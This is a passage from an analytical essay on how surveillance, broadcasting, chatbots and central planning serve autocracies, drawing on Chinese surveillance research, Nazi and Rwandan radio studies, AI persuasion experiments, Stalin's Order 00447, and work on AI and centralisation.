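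People also adapt to being watched. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in daily life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to the surveillance and reassess the risks. Those who remain afraid may hide more. Xu points out that visible repression teaches people to conceal their opinions, which makes the government's information worse over time. Governments therefore have a reason to keep arrests quiet.

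A government may find this easier with machines than with informers. In a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) found that both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but that digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and in the regime. East Germans had to wonder which of their friends reported to the Stasi. A camera gives people less reason to suspect their friends, and so perhaps less reason to guard what they say.

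### The people behind the cameras

Pei thinks the attention to facial recognition is misplaced. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the backbone of Chinese surveillance. He bases this on local government yearbooks, which sometimes disclose the number of informers and targets. From these he estimates that general informers make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, most of them unpaid.

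East Germany's 189,000 informers were about 1.2% of its population. China appears to use almost as many informers per head as the Stasi did, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of informer. It has far fewer professional officers per head. Pei told Kuo that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, whereas it would need 8.4 million to match the Stasi's size relative to the population. Universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much of the remaining work at their own expense, coordinated by Communist Party committees at every level.

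The camera networks have a similar division of labour. The police run Skynet, which covers the cities. The party's local committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, a newer network that reaches far into the countryside. Local governments, businesses and residential communities pay for many of its parts. Other autocracies can buy the equipment cheaply from China, but Pei doubts they will get the same results without a party that has members in every workplace.

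*AI-tocracy* does not contradict this, since a technology can reduce protest even if the system does not mainly depend on it. The study counts police recruits but not informers, so it cannot show whether the police came to need fewer informers. Pei's evidence is also limited. He concedes that researchers know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are secret and most studies rely on government purchasing records. The yearbooks he used describe a system that local governments built mostly before language models could read messages in bulk.

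On Pei's figures, the Chinese system is good at watching a small number of people closely. Its two main blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million names, just under 1% of the population. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign a team of five people to a single important target. Pei warns that the system could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1% of the population into protest or other anti-government activity. That would be about 14 million people, and assigning a team of five to each would take 70 million watchers. AI could read their messages at little cost, but someone who leaves his phone at home and covers his face can escape most of the equipment, and the police would still have to send somebody to follow him.

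## Addressing the whole population, from radio to chatbots

A government that can persuade its subjects needs to watch fewer of them. Tolstoy called this persuasion "hypnotizing" the people, and before radio it required a teacher or a priest in every district. Radio let one speaker address a whole country at once. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the court at Nuremberg in 1946 that such technology had put an entire people under one man's control.

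### Speer's statement

In his closing statement to the court on 31 August, Speer argued that Hitler's dictatorship was the first to use every modern technical means to dominate its own people. He said that radio and loudspeakers had deprived eighty million people of independent thought and subjected them to the will of one man. Telephones and teleprinters had carried orders directly to the lowest offices, where a new type of official obeyed them uncritically.

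In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), the novelist Aldous Huxley quoted the statement at length and largely took it at face value. He added that would-be dictators had gained new tools since Hitler's day, including television and magnetic tape, and that Big Brother could now be almost as omnipresent as God.

Speer had a strong motive to blame technology, because the prosecutors had charged him over the forced labourers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates who worked in the arms industry. Schröder (2016), in *Die (Nicht-)Verantwortung des Technikers* ("The (Non-)Responsibility of the Technician"), argues that everything Speer said about technology was tactical. As a member of the government he accepted a vague "overall responsibility", but he denied any legal guilt and presented himself as an unpolitical expert. If machines had enslaved the Germans, neither the Germans nor their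 experts were much to blame. This contradicted his own emphasis on how independently he had acted against Hitler in the last weeks of the war.

The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Speer's Final Statement*, a page about the film of the speech, says Speer did not speak a word in his own defence, but if Schröder is right, the whole speech was a defence. The judges convicted Speer but spared his life, and he served twenty years in prison.

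Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had said much the same in August 1933, when he claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. But he ran the radio, so he too had a motive for saying this, and the two men's agreement is weak evidence.

### What German radio did

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested the claim using two sudden changes in German radio broadcasts. Until 1929 the radio carried mostly music, lectures and other non-political programmes. The democratic government then added political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis and the Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same transmitters broadcast Nazi propaganda.

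The researchers estimated each locality's radio signal from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain between them and the locality. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without good reception. If radio had simply reached places that were already friendlier, or less friendly, to the Nazis, its effect should not have reversed when the political slant of the programmes did.

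Radio's effect on the Nazi vote did reverse. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The estimated 2.9 points that radio added in 1933 are about a quarter of what the party had gained since the previous election, four months earlier. The Nazis had controlled the radio for only five weeks, and were aiming mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a set.

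These are substantial effects for an election campaign, but they fall far short of Speer's claim. The Nazis had become the largest party in July 1932, with 37.3% of the vote, before they controlled the radio. By the March 1933 election they controlled the radio and the police and had arrested the Communist leaders, yet most people still voted for other parties. But the comparison may miss some of radio's influence, because people without a set could hear the news from neighbours who had one.

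Elections after March 1933 are poor evidence of what Germans thought, so for the later years the researchers looked at what people did voluntarily. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. On average, radio increased both. The increase was largest in places with a long history of antisemitism, such as towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, radio reduced both.

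This backfire helps explain how the propaganda worked. Broadcasts can change minds, or they can simply let people who already hate their neighbours know that the government won't punish them. Knowing that could not have made anyone less willing to denounce Jews, so at least part of the effect came from listeners who changed their minds, in one direction or the other. This makes broadcasting an imprecise tool for a ruler, who sends the same words to believers and doubters. A message that inflames believers may put doubters off.

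### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and organised a genocide in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated the station's effect from differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A hilltop between a village and the transmitter can block the signal, while the next village receives it clearly. He compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted.

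A village with one standard deviation more radio coverage had 12–13% more participants. Coverage by another station, which did not incite genocide, made no difference. He attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or a tenth of the total. The share was higher in organised militias, at about 22,000 of 77,000 members. He attributes some 16,000 of these to reception in neighbouring villages and only 6,000 to reception in their own. This fits interviews suggesting that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited other men in person.

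In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular belief that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. He surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in fifteen prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them face to face. The most extreme broadcasts on record also date mainly from mid-May onwards, when most of the victims were already dead.

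The two studies' findings are more similar than they seem, since the 15% who said that radio led them to attack is not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of a tenth. These men were also more often leaders and committed more violence than the others. But perpetrators may lie about their motives, or may have tuned in because they already hated Tutsis.

Danning (2018) makes a more direct challenge in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objecting that reception at home is a poor measure of listening. In Yanagizawa-Drott's data, only about 20% of Rwandans had reception, yet 34% of households owned a radio. People may have carried their radios to fields high on the slopes, listened in bars or heard the news from others. One militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and then climb down to tell a crowd what he had heard. When Danning removed radio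 reception from the statistical model, its predictions for villages outside the sample got no worse.

That is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but it doesn't show that the effect was zero, because a small influence can be real and still add little to a prediction. Random errors about who was listening would also tend to hide an effect rather than create one. Both sides accept that radio worked largely through local people. RTLM's announcers made it clear that killers would go unpunished and that anyone who refused was an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible because militias did kill Hutus who refused.

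### A broadcaster that answers

A chatbot can listen to an objection and reply to it, as Rwanda's recruiters did in person and the country's radio station could not. If an argument puts somebody off, the chatbot can switch to another, so it may avoid some of the backlash that Nazi radio provoked. Political parties have always had agitators who could do this, but they need one for every conversation, and agitators have opinions of their own. A single AI model can talk to millions of people at once. Its operator can change what it argues in all those conversations by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation and that users normally can't see.

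A chatbot could hold a conversation with each of 50 million adults for about $1.5 million, or about three cents per person. This estimate uses the prices assumed earlier for reading intercepted calls. It also assumes that the chatbot sends each person ten replies of 300 words, and rereads its instructions and the conversation so far before each reply. Canvassers who earned $10 an hour and spent ten minutes with each person would need more than eight million hours and cost about $83 million, without counting travel. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost less than a fifth as much as the canvassers.

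Cheap conversations with chatbots are useful to a ruler only if they persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

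The advantage seems to come from quantity, since an AI system can produce more relevant information than a person can type in the same time. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. So AI would spare a ruler the need to find, train and trust large numbers of skilled persuaders, but it would not give him a secret technique of mind control. The results may not fully carry over to his purposes, because many people already approve of giving to a children's charity, and it is harder to persuade a man to be loyal after the police have arrested his brother.

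A ruler might prefer that people did not notice the persuasion at all. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points. The gap was narrower on the study's three-question index of attitudes, but the open conversation still had about ten times the effect.

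The covert figure is an average over everybody who received the manipulated chatbot, including any who hardly ever mentioned the policy. A chatbot that can argue only when the subject comes up gets few chances to do so. The researchers also found no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks, though a ruler could continue the persuasion for years. One point might decide a close election, so covert persuasion could matter to a leader who still has to win one, but it would do little for a despot whom most of the population hates.

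Open persuasion is stronger, but people can see it, refuse it and show the transcript to others. A despot could make the conversations compulsory, for instance in schools or for passport applicants. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part and had no reason to fear disagreeing. Someone who thinks the police will read the conversation may pretend to be convinced.

Neither experiment tested a monopoly, because participants could look up the other side of the argument or ask somebody else. A government that controlled every assistant could influence people without arguing, by leaving things out. For example, someone who asked why there was no bread would hear about the bad harvest but not about the strike.

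### Media that escaped control

Past governments rarely managed to keep such a monopoly. Nazi Germany made listening to foreign stations a crime in September 1939, and its courts sentenced some people to death for spreading what they had heard, but many Germans kept listening to the BBC. The Soviet Union jammed Western broadcasts for most of the period from 1948 to 1988, at great expense, but never blocked them completely. Straus notes that even during the genocide in Rwanda, people could hear the BBC, Voice of America and the rebels' station.

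Soviet dissidents also typed out banned texts with carbon paper and passed them from hand to hand, a practice known as samizdat, or self-publishing. Whether such a text spreads depends on a simple product:

*R* = *c* × *r* × *p*

Here *c* is the number of copies a typist makes, *r* is the number of people who read each copy and *p* is the share of readers who copy the text again. If *R* is above 1, each round of copying is larger than the last. With five copies and ten readers for each, the text spreads if more than 2% of readers retype it. If the police frighten all but 1% of readers out of retyping it, each round is half the size of the last and the text dies out. Better copying machines make the police's task harder. If each person who copies a recording makes a hundred cassettes, and ten people hear each one, it spreads if more than one listener in a thousand copies it again.

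The Shah's government controlled radio and television in Iran, but in 1978 followers of the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini copied his speeches onto cassettes and distributed them through mosques and bazaars. Huxley had listed magnetic tape among the dictator's new tools twenty years earlier, but here it helped to bring down the Shah, who fled in January 1979. Khomeini's supporters then took over the broadcasting stations and used them to defend their own despotism.

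People who receive forbidden news do not always act on it. Danning mentions two studies of this. Gagliarducci and colleagues (2017) linked sunspot-related changes in BBC reception in wartime Italy to changes in resistance activity, but Crabtree and colleagues (2015) found no connection between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. Italian partisans already had weapons and armed bands, and Khomeini's listeners had the mosques. Most East Germans watched Western television for decades without any comparable organisation. Outside information may therefore have the most effect on people who already have some means of acting on it, much as RTLM had its greatest effect through the militias.

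### Could a state monopolise AI assistants?

China has gone some way towards a monopoly. Since August 2023 it has required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and it blocks ChatGPT. A block on foreign chatbots is in one respect easier to enforce than a ban on foreign radio, because users have to send questions over a network that the state can monitor or cut, whereas shortwave listeners send nothing for the police to intercept. Encrypted connections get round the block, but they take some effort, and the state can punish people for using them.

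A model that needs no network is harder to control. Anyone can already download an open-weight model, and the smaller ones fit on a memory stick and run on an ordinary laptop. In the samizdat formula, *c* has almost no limit. A government could make possession a crime, much as Romania made owners register their typewriters from 1983, but the police would have to search computers to find the files. It could also allow only computers that run only approved software, but that would hamper its own programmers.

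A smuggled model would still be a limited replacement for the BBC. It could explain a country's history or criticise official doctrine, but it would have no information about yesterday's demonstration unless somebody brought in the news as well. It would also probably be weaker than the state's own assistant, which runs in large data centres. Most people who want help with homework or a tax form would use whatever was free and already on their phones. A state could therefore probably keep most of its population on approved assistants most of the time, but it could not keep every other model out.

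Even users who stay with the approved assistant may not believe it. According to Yanagizawa-Drott, Rwandans considered RTLM a credible news source and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda, the government station. On the morning after the president's assassination, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported events. If an assistant withheld information whenever something important happened, its users would learn to look elsewhere. It would have to be accurate and useful on nearly all other subjects for users to believe it on the few that matter most to the ruler.

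The ruler would also have to choose between using an assistant to persuade people and using it to spy on them. Unlike a radio set, an assistant can record every question and report anyone who asks about a banned demonstration. Once arrests make this known, people will hide their doubts from the assistant, and it can no longer address those doubts.

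## Deciding from the centre and the Soviet case

A ruler whose subjects hide their doubts has to govern without knowing what they think. Joseph Stalin, who led the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until 1953, had this problem while running an entire economy. His rule is the closest historical test of Herzen's forecast. The state owned the telegraph, railways, radio and nearly every factory, and the Communist Party had destroyed or taken over the institutions that might have restrained it. The test is inexact because Soviet subjects progressed too, and most learned to read. But the government kept control of communications and weapons. It could make every region carry out an order within weeks, yet it misjudged its own harvests and was unprepared for the German invasion of 1941.

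### Order 00447

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo, the party's highest committee, decided to ask the regions how many "anti-Soviet elements" they had on file. A telegram gave them five days to answer. On 30 July Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the political police (the NKVD), signed Order 00447. Its targets included criminals, clergy, members of banned parties and former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich and stripped of their property).

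The order gave each region two quotas, one for people to shoot and one for people to send to camps or prisons, usually for eight to ten years. According to the translation of Yezhov's order in *Mass Repressions* (1937), the Leningrad region had to shoot 4,000 people and imprison 10,000. The quotas for the whole country came to 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Paul Gregory, in *The Great Terror*, calculates that the police had to carry out 883 executions and obtain 2,240 prison sentences every working day for four months.

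The police drew up lists of suspects from card catalogues of passports, criminal records and people expelled from the party. Local squads arrested and routinely tortured them, then sent the files to a troika, a panel of three officials that never saw the accused and allowed no appeal. The Leningrad troika sentenced 658 people to death in one day. Squads reported to Moscow every five days or so, by telegram or post, and had to telegraph at once if they discovered a new conspiracy.

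Yezhov forbade the regions to exceed their quotas without permission, but invited them to ask for more. The Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) includes one such request. Yuly Kaganovich, the party secretary in Gorky, about 400 km east of Moscow, telegraphed Stalin at 10.11 pm on 4 February 1938, and the message arrived at 11.50 pm. Kaganovich reported that the troika had sentenced 9,600 people and finished its work, and he asked to shoot another 3,000 and imprison another 2,000.

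Four days earlier, the Politburo had raised the execution quotas of 22 republics and regions by a total of more than 40,000, according to the resolution in the Bukovsky Archive's *Dealing with "Anti-Soviet Elements"* (2017). The Politburo told all other republics and regions to finish by 15 February. Gorky was not among the 22, so Kaganovich was asking for an exception to that decision.

The table compares the original quotas with two historians' totals. The quotas come from *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937* and the totals from *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, both on the website The Dmitriev Affair.

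| | Original quota | Nicolas Werth's total | Arseny Roginsky's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 75,950 | 387,000 | 443,220 |
| Sent to camps or prisons | 193,000 | about 380,000 | 388,672 |

The operation lasted sixteen months instead of four. The police imprisoned about twice as many people as the original plan required, and shot five to six times as many. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to this order, but that is close to the total usually given for all operations in those two years combined.

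Moscow authorised most of the increase in victims. Graziosi (2008), in *Nicolas Werth, L'ivrogne et la marchande de fleurs*, a review of Werth's book on the Terror, reports that the Politburo allowed 184,750 additional victims and Yezhov personally allowed about 300,000. Nobody knows how many of these Stalin approved in private, but Yezhov spent hundreds of hours in Stalin's office.

The regions pushed the numbers up as well. Gregory explains that a local leader who did not ask for more risked looking lazy, or even like an enemy. The police chief in Tomsk urged his men on because their colleagues in the Urals were well ahead. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) concludes that the regions played a "significant, but subordinate, role". Targets had grown in a similar way during the campaign to collectivise farming. *The Campaign to Eliminate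 the Kulak as a Class, Winter 1929–1930* describes how officials kept raising the numbers as plans passed down the chain of command.

Order 00447 is strong evidence for the capacity claim. With telegrams, trains and card files, a government in one city directed killings across a sixth of the world's land. But the reports it got back were largely fiction. Once the police had used up their files, they had to invent enemies. According to Graziosi, the police chief in Sverdlovsk demanded group cases of espionage and terrorism, so his officers split into "intellectuals", who wrote the conspiracies, and "breakers", who forced people to sign. They filled in two standard confessions, one for leaders and one for followers, and relabelled old industrial accidents as sabotage. The police used each invented conspiracy to justify more arrests. They also falsified the statistics on their victims' social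 origins to show that they had hit the right groups.

### Harvests and a census

The government's information about food was also poor. It put the 1932 grain harvest at almost 70 million tonnes, while Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, estimate 55 to 60 million. The state still took grain for the cities and for export, and more than five million people died in the famine that followed. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Soviet Statistics under Stalinism*, traces the distortions to over-ambitious planning and adds that an attempt to correct them in 1932 failed because the government was covering up the famine. When a Ukrainian party official asked for help for the starving, Stalin accused him of making up a fable to frighten the leadership.

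Stalin had reason to be suspicious, since peasants gained by hiding grain and local officials gained by pleading for lower deliveries. Even a true report of hunger therefore looked to him like an excuse. He responded by relying less on the farms' own figures. From 1933, commissions cut sample squares in the fields and estimated the crop before the harvest. For years they could deduct no more than 10% for losses, although actual losses averaged at least 25%. For every 100 tonnes of standing grain, the state expected at least 90, but on average no more than 75 reached the barn.

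The commissions thus replaced the peasants' bias with the state's. The farms' annual reports were more reliable because they were written after the grain was handed over, when the state could no longer use the reports to demand more.

The census of January 1937 counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than Stalin's public claims implied. The government suppressed the results and arrested leading statisticians. Wheatcroft considers the repeat census of 1939 more realistic, so fear did not distort every figure equally. The grain figures, however, remained distorted until the end of Stalin's rule.

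### The warnings of June 1941

Stalin received plenty of warnings that Germany would attack on 22 June 1941. Jesse Greenspan reports on History.com that Soviet intelligence gave him the exact or nearly exact date at least 47 times in the ten days before the invasion. Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the security police, recalled in Espionage History Archive's *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015) that a message from Berlin on 16 June gave the exact day. Stalin summoned him to a meeting on the 17th. Fitin may have embellished the story, since the surviving report says only that the attack could come at any time. Kirill Anderson's *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* describes a note Stalin wrote about an agent who had predicted the attack for 21 or 22 June. In it, Stalin cursed the agent as a "disinformer".

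The warnings were hard to interpret. Weapons and Warfare lists earlier reports that named 18 May, 25 May, early June and 15 June, and all these dates passed without an attack. Germany was spreading false stories, and Britain wanted the Soviet Union in the war. An honest analyst could have concluded that the latest date was no more reliable than the earlier ones.

But Stalin had made honest analysis dangerous. He had already ordered several chiefs of military intelligence shot. In July 1940 he removed another, Ivan Proskurov, and appointed Filipp Golikov, who dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. According to HistoryNet's review of David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*, officials withheld some reports from Stalin and altered others to suit his belief that Hitler would deal with Britain first. On the first day of the invasion, the Soviet air force lost more than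 a thousand aircraft, most of them on the ground.

### Why more messages did not mean more knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained why a central authority would know too little even if everybody told it the truth. His *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) answered economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge the board would need is about particular circumstances, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which warehouse has stock to spare. People hold this knowledge briefly and often can't put it into words.

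He therefore wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot and coordinate them through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise without needing to know why. A Soviet farm chairman might know how much grain had rotted in the rain, but no price or other signal carried that fact to Moscow. Instead, the commissions applied a 10% allowance for losses.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, was more concerned with the people who received the messages. His essay "Cracks in the Monolith" (1954) argued that a dictatorship that insists on a single source of decisions will overload it. A standard formula for queues, which is not Deutsch's own, shows how suddenly this happens. If matters arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average wait for a decision is

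*W* = 1/(*c* − *n*)

where *c* is the number of matters the centre can settle in a day and *n* is the number that arrive. If it can settle 100 and receives 90, the average wait is about two and a half hours. At 99 the wait is a full day, and at 100 or more the backlog keeps growing. The telegraph raised *n* but did little for *c*. In the middle of the Terror, as Graziosi relates, the chief prosecutor asked Stalin for permission to charge several managers with sabotaging Leningrad's trolleybuses. Stalin replied in detail, and even chose the article of the criminal code.

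A ruler can shorten the queue by delegating. Deutsch thought this would eventually break the regime's unity, because officials in the middle would acquire information, followers and opinions of their own. Stalin's purges kept such officials weak. The police arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the party congress of 1934, and inexperienced replacements had every reason to refer even minor decisions, such as those about trolleybuses, to Stalin. Váňa, in *Aplikovatelnost teorie komunikace na zkoumání politických systémů* ("The Applicability of Communication Theory to the Study of Political Systems"), later adapted Deutsch's theory into six abilities that a political system needs to survive: creating, receiving and processing information, and making, applying and reviewing decisions. Stalin's state was very bad at reviewing decisions, though it was very good at applying them.

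In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe added an argument that, unlike these two, depends on fear. He called it the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell whether they support him, because loyal subjects and plotters both praise him. Repression therefore makes him safer from open opposition but less sure of everybody around him. For this reason, Wintrobe expected dictators to buy loyalty with jobs and privileges as well as punish disloyalty.

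Sending more reports doesn't solve the problem if what officials report doesn't depend on the harvest. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the harvest in a district has failed. If officials admit 80% of real failures and raise a false alarm in 10% of good years, a favourable report lowers the chance of failure to about 9%. But if they are so frightened that they report a failure in 5% of years whether or not the harvest has failed, the chance stays at 30% however many favourable reports arrive.

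Fear also affects whom the ruler listens to. *Why did Putin invade Ukraine*, a University of Chicago working paper, models this as a spiral. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him. He then prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and their bad advice makes serious mistakes more likely. Golikov's appointment fits this pattern, though one case can't show that the spiral is general.

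### How far technology explains the Terror

Cold War theorists of totalitarianism treated modern technology as one of its conditions. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), listed six features of such regimes: an official ideology, a single party, a terroristic police, central control of the economy, and near-monopolies of weapons and of mass communication. They called the two near-monopolies "technologically conditioned" and considered totalitarian rule impossible before modern industry. But technology could not be a sufficient condition, since Britain and the United States had the same radios and machine guns.

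Hannah Arendt gave technology a smaller part in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), stressing ideology, terror and the loneliness of people who had lost their place in society. One passage describes a tsarist police filing system in which a suspect's card showed his name in a circle, with lines joining it to the names of his acquaintances. She wrote that the totalitarian police dreamed of a gigantic wall map showing who was connected to whom, which she thought possible in theory but difficult to make. Police with a country's phone records can now draw such a map with ordinary software.

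Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives mostly point to other causes. Graziosi argues that other dictatorships had similar tensions between the leader's clique and the administration, or between the capital and the provinces, without killing hundreds of thousands of their own people in peacetime. He emphasises the Bolsheviks' belief in class war and plots, Stalin's personality, and the experience of the civil war of 1918–1921, when many of the later NKVD chiefs joined the political police. He also finds it convincing that Stalin wanted to remove possible traitors before a European war. The choice of victims supports this, since the police arrested 143,810 people and shot 111,071 in a separate operation against supposed Polish spies.

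The timing supports the historians. Stalin had much the same telegraph lines and card files in 1935, before the mass operations, as in 1939, after he had stopped them. These tools therefore cannot explain why the killing began in August 1937 and ended in November 1938, though they do help explain how it reached every region within weeks of the order.

### The case that AI favours the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI undermines Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. They consider AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Such AI could turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and let the headquarters process far more data at once.

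Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The managers can work with the headquarters but not directly with each other. The parties first decide who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes, and afterwards they share the proceeds. They divide these by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add by joining the others, taken over every possible order of joining.

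Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with the headquarters and one café. If the headquarters directs both cafés together, that value is λ times as high. If the manager works alone, he can realise only a share α of it. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, his reward for the extra effort is

- λ*v*/6 if the headquarters owns the cafés
- *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if each manager owns his own.

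The last term is there because an owner can walk away and still earn something. Central ownership gives the manager more reason to work if

λ > 1 + 3α

Owning everything never reduces the headquarters' own incentive to make an effort, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, the condition would require coordination to make his effort at least 60% more productive.

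In Hayek's case, managers cannot pass on what they know. A café is useless to anyone without its manager's knowledge, so headquarters gains nothing by bringing the second café into a deal with the first manager. The factor λ drops out of the manager's reward, and local ownership is better. If AI can record what the manager knows, λ returns and ownership by headquarters may be better.

The model also includes a version of Deutsch's overload. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is better if

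λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 50 branches and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only five branches will find centralisation worthwhile if coordination makes effort about twelve times as productive. If AI lets it follow all 50, a 21% productivity gain is enough. These are sufficient conditions, so centralisation could be worthwhile even with smaller gains.

The chapter predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Its early evidence comes mostly from ordinary information technology. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. In American retailing, the four largest firms' market share rose from under 15% in the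 1970s to over 40%. This is consistent with the model, but cheap imports, mergers and weak competition policy could also have made retailers larger. When Anthropic let a language model run a small shop in 2025, it made some absurd decisions and failed to make a profit.

Bloom and colleagues, by contrast, found that easier access to information moved decisions down to plant managers. The two results are compatible because those managers were receiving knowledge, whereas the managers Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe pass theirs to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also flow out from headquarters, but they expect centralisation to prevail where branches depend heavily on one another.

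They name several conditions that would still favour local decisions:

- Some knowledge may resist recording, such as a reading of somebody's face or experience of very rare cases.
- A decision may be too urgent to wait for a signal. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again.
- In turbulent times, a quick reaction to local events may be worth more than coordination.
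- Laws may limit mergers or require a human decision, and people may insist on a human judge or doctor.

A despot could repeal such laws and ignore such preferences, so the last condition protects people only where something already restrains the ruler.

More important for the Soviet comparison, nobody in the model lies. A manager may make too little effort, but he does not report grain that doesn't exist or force an innocent man to confess. The model explains how AI could relieve Hayek's and Deutsch's problems but barely addresses Wintrobe's.

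### Machine learning and a regime's own errors

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument about governments in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He wrote that democracies did better in the twentieth century partly because they spread information and decisions among many people, while the Soviet Union tried to concentrate both in one place. Because machine learning works better with more data, he argued, the concentration that had been a handicap for such governments "may become their decisive advantage".

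Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that the data will contain the regime's mistakes. A democratic government learns from elections, newspapers and protests when a policy has failed, whereas an autocracy has to rely on numbers from officials whose careers depend on them. After an epidemic in 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities did not use the system and punished a doctor who raised the alarm. They kept reporting "no new cases" until important political meetings were over.

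Machine learning can make such errors reinforce themselves. Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police send 60% of their officers to one and make 60 of their 100 arrests there. A model trained on those arrests will recommend sending 60% of the officers there again, and next year's arrests will appear to confirm the recommendation. Democracies have this problem too, but people whom the police wrongly target can complain with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the officials may have the same bias as the model.

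The essay mostly argued for its claims rather than testing them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell called them plausible but unproven and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. China is a good place to look for evidence because its platforms have handed much of their censorship to AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), human reviewers could not keep up with the country's internet users, who numbered 1.05 billion by 2023.

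Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He then tested how well AI could learn to censor from such data. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when people say what they otherwise hide. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the model considerably, so the censors benefited from free discussion abroad.

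This result probably understates what current AI can do. Large language models are trained on text from all over the world, including a great deal of uncensored Chinese text, which contains the kind of criticism that Yang's censors missed. But recognising a forbidden opinion is easier than finding out how many people hold it. If nobody in a province dares to complain, reading every message from that province won't reveal how close it is to revolt.

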